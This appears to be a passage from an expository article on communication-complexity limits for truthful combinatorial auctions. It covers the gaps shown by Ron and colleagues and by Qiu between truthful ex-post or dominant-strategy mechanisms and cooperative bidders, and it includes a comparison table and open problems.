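In one of these splits, Bob and Carol might love cells 1 and 2, or they might love cells 3 and 4. Suppose Ann's menu is the same in both cases, and she values cells 1 and 2 together at 73.

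- If her price is below 73, she wins cells 1 and 2. When Bob and Carol love those cells, welfare is at most 75, although it could have been 198.
- If her price is above 73, she wins nothing of value. When Bob and Carol love cells 3 and 4, everyone could have been satisfied for a welfare of 271. The simple proof claims that a short protocol gets only 100 from Bob and Carol, since dividing items between two subadditive bidders is hard.

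These shares are 38% and 37%, and both approach 36.6% if the valuations are scaled up and Ann's value is adjusted to match.

The claim about Bob and Carol is wrong because Ann, by naming the bundle she wants, can tell them which of the exponentially many splits matters. Bob and Carol can then each use two bits to say which cell of that split they love. The auctioneer gives each of them that cell, for a welfare of 198 even if Ann gets nothing. Dividing the items is hard only for bidders who don't know which split matters. Ron and colleagues don't know whether a truthful mechanism could use Ann's information to do better than 0.366 for these valuations.

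### Adding a second layer

Ron and colleagues fix the proof by making Ann's hint much less useful. In the new construction, there are exponentially many ways to split the items into two parts, and for each split nearly all of a bidder's value lies in one of the parts. Each part can be split into two pieces in exponentially many ways, and the bidder loves one piece from each of these smaller splits. Ann wants one of the parts. She reveals the larger split when she names that part, but Bob and Carol still have to find a smaller split for which they love different pieces.

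Dividing the items well is now hard even with the hint. Suppose first that Bob and Carol have the same valuation. In this construction, the value of any bundle plus the value of the remaining items taken together is 100, so no division gives Bob and Carol more than 100 in total.

A short protocol has fewer possible transcripts than there are valuations, so for some pair of different valuations v and w, the bidders write the same messages whether Bob and Carol both have v or both have w. As in the proof that limits taxation complexity, they also write these messages when Bob has v and Carol has w, so the auctioneer makes the same allocation.

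If the bidders end by stating the value of what they receive, the transcript also determines the welfare. Welfare is at most 100 when neither valuation leaves Ann with anything of value, so it is also at most 100 when Bob has v and Carol has w. But v and w can be chosen to favour different pieces of some smaller split, in which case Bob and Carol could have received a total value of 198.

The same argument applies when Bob and Carol work out Ann's menu. If they communicate too little, they will send the same messages, and so give Ann the same price, in some case where the rest of the items are worthless to them and in another where those items are valuable. Ron and colleagues combine the two arguments to find four valuations for which the auction must do badly in at least one case. A protocol needs exponential communication to avoid all such groups of four.

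For m items, Ron and colleagues prove a limit of $0.366 + 12/\log m$. This approaches 0.366 so slowly that there must be about $10^{27}$ items before it falls below the 1/2 that cooperative bidders can secure.

### Who might be single-minded

In these hard cases Ann is always single-minded, and Bob and Carol are always subadditive. But the theorem doesn't apply if the auctioneer knows this in advance, because Dobzinski's results about menus require every bidder's class to contain all subadditive valuations, or all XOS valuations in the two-bidder version.

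With two bidders, the limit of 0.618 applies only if each bidder might be single-minded or have an XOS valuation. If the auctioneer knows that Ann is single-minded and Bob has an XOS valuation, Ann can name her bundle and its value, and Bob can say whether giving it to her increases welfare. With VCG payments, this achieves the full welfare in ex-post equilibrium.

The gap also depends on the number of bidders. The 0.366 limit still holds with more bidders, and cooperative bidders can still secure 1/2 if their number grows no faster than log m. Beyond that, the auctioneer can no longer try every choice of which single-minded bidders to satisfy. In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues proved that with many subadditive and single-minded bidders, even cooperative protocols with polynomial communication can't secure more than about 1/3. This is below 0.366, so the theorem by Ron and colleagues no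 longer shows a gap when there are many such bidders.

Surprisingly, single-minded bidders make cooperation harder, even though each can send their whole valuation in a short message. Suppose the items form a grid with 100 columns. Each single-minded bidder wants one complete column. Each XOS bidder wants items from one row and has an exponentially long list of ten-column sets, any of which would satisfy them. If one set is on every XOS bidder's list, the auctioneer can give those ten columns to the XOS bidders and the other 90 to the single-minded bidders.

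But finding the common set takes exponential communication. Without it, the auctioneer must satisfy either mostly the XOS bidders or mostly the single-minded ones, and achieves only about half of the welfare. For subadditive bidders, Qiu and colleagues also make the items within each column hard to divide, which lowers the share to about 1/3.

They still consider the method of Ron and colleagues the most promising way to prove a limit for many bidders, because Dobzinski's theorem about finding a menu holds for any number of bidders.

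### Ex-post and dominant-strategy limits compared

The table lists proven results for mechanisms with polynomial communication. Ratios are factors above 1, and expressions containing m leave out constant factors. The limits for many bidders apply only to deterministic mechanisms.

| Guarantee | Class | Bidders | Truthful mechanisms can't beat | Cooperative bidders can achieve | Gap | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
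| Ex-post | XOS | 2 | 1.341 | 1.333 | 1.006 | Assadi and colleagues |
| Ex-post | XOS or single-minded | 2 | 1.618 | 1.333 | 1.21 | Ron and colleagues |
| Ex-post | Subadditive or single-minded | 3 | 2.732 | 2 | 1.37 | Ron and colleagues |
| Dominant-strategy | Weighted matroid rank | 2 | 1.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 | Qiu |
| Dominant-strategy | Gross substitutes | Many | $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ | 1 | $(m/\log m)^{1/7}$ | Qiu |
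| Dominant-strategy | XOS | Many | $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ | 1.58 | $(m/\log m)^{1/5}$ | Qiu |
| Dominant-strategy | General monotone | Many | $m/\log m$ | $\sqrt{m}$ | $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ | Qiu |

The ex-post gaps are constants partly because they concern only a few bidders. With n bidders, selling everything as one lot has a ratio of at most n, so no limit for three bidders can exceed 3, and a limit can grow with m only if the number of bidders also grows. Qiu's auctions for XOS valuations, for example, have on the order of $(m/\log m)^{4/5}$ bidders.

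Qiu's method can't easily produce an impossibility result for ex-post mechanisms with so many bidders, because it relies on the dominant-strategy requirement forcing bidders to commit in the first round, whereas an ex-post mechanism can make full use of later rounds. An ex-post result needs auctions in which truthful prices are hard to find no matter how many rounds are allowed. Dobzinski's reduction to one-round algorithms gives such results, but only for two bidders.

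Ex-post gaps that grow with m exist when computing time is limited instead of communication. For submodular bidders, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves about 63% of the best welfare. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a polynomial-time truthful mechanism can't achieve a ratio much better than $\sqrt{m}$, even with randomness. But Assadi and colleagues explain that these proofs count the time a bidder needs to choose a favourite bundle at posted prices, which can be hard to compute even though stating the choice takes only m bits. Posted-price mechanisms that leave this calculation to the bidders, such as the one by Rubinstein and Singla, have ratios far better than $\sqrt{m}$. The limits on computing time therefore don't imply similar limits on communication.

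### General valuations

For general valuations, nobody has proved that deterministic ex-post mechanisms must do worse than the $\sqrt{m}$ approximation for cooperative bidders, but the best known mechanism achieves only order $m/\log m$. In 2022, Dobzinski and colleagues described whether such a mechanism could reach $\sqrt{m}$ as a major open problem, and Qiu's October 2026 results leave it open.

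A gap could appear only with many bidders, because when n is well below $\sqrt{m}$, selling the items as one lot matches the best cooperative ratio. It could also appear only for deterministic mechanisms, because a randomised mechanism achieves order $\sqrt{m}$.

Qiu points out that a deterministic mechanism that beats order $m/\log m$ would have to lack four properties of the best known one. The best known mechanism has dominant strategies, picks the best allocation from a fixed list, queries only the values of particular bundles, and runs in polynomial time. Researchers have proved that a mechanism with any one of these properties can't beat order $m/\log m$.

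Dobzinski offered a self-described "wild speculation" about when requiring truthfulness hurts performance. For gross substitutes, it does not, and VCG presents far more menus than the length of its protocol would suggest. For general valuations, a short protocol can present only a limited number of menus, and he suspects that truthful mechanisms perform poorly in classes like this. Confirming this by counting menus would require showing that every truthful rule with a ratio close to $\sqrt{m}$ presents so many menus that naming one takes exponentially many bits.
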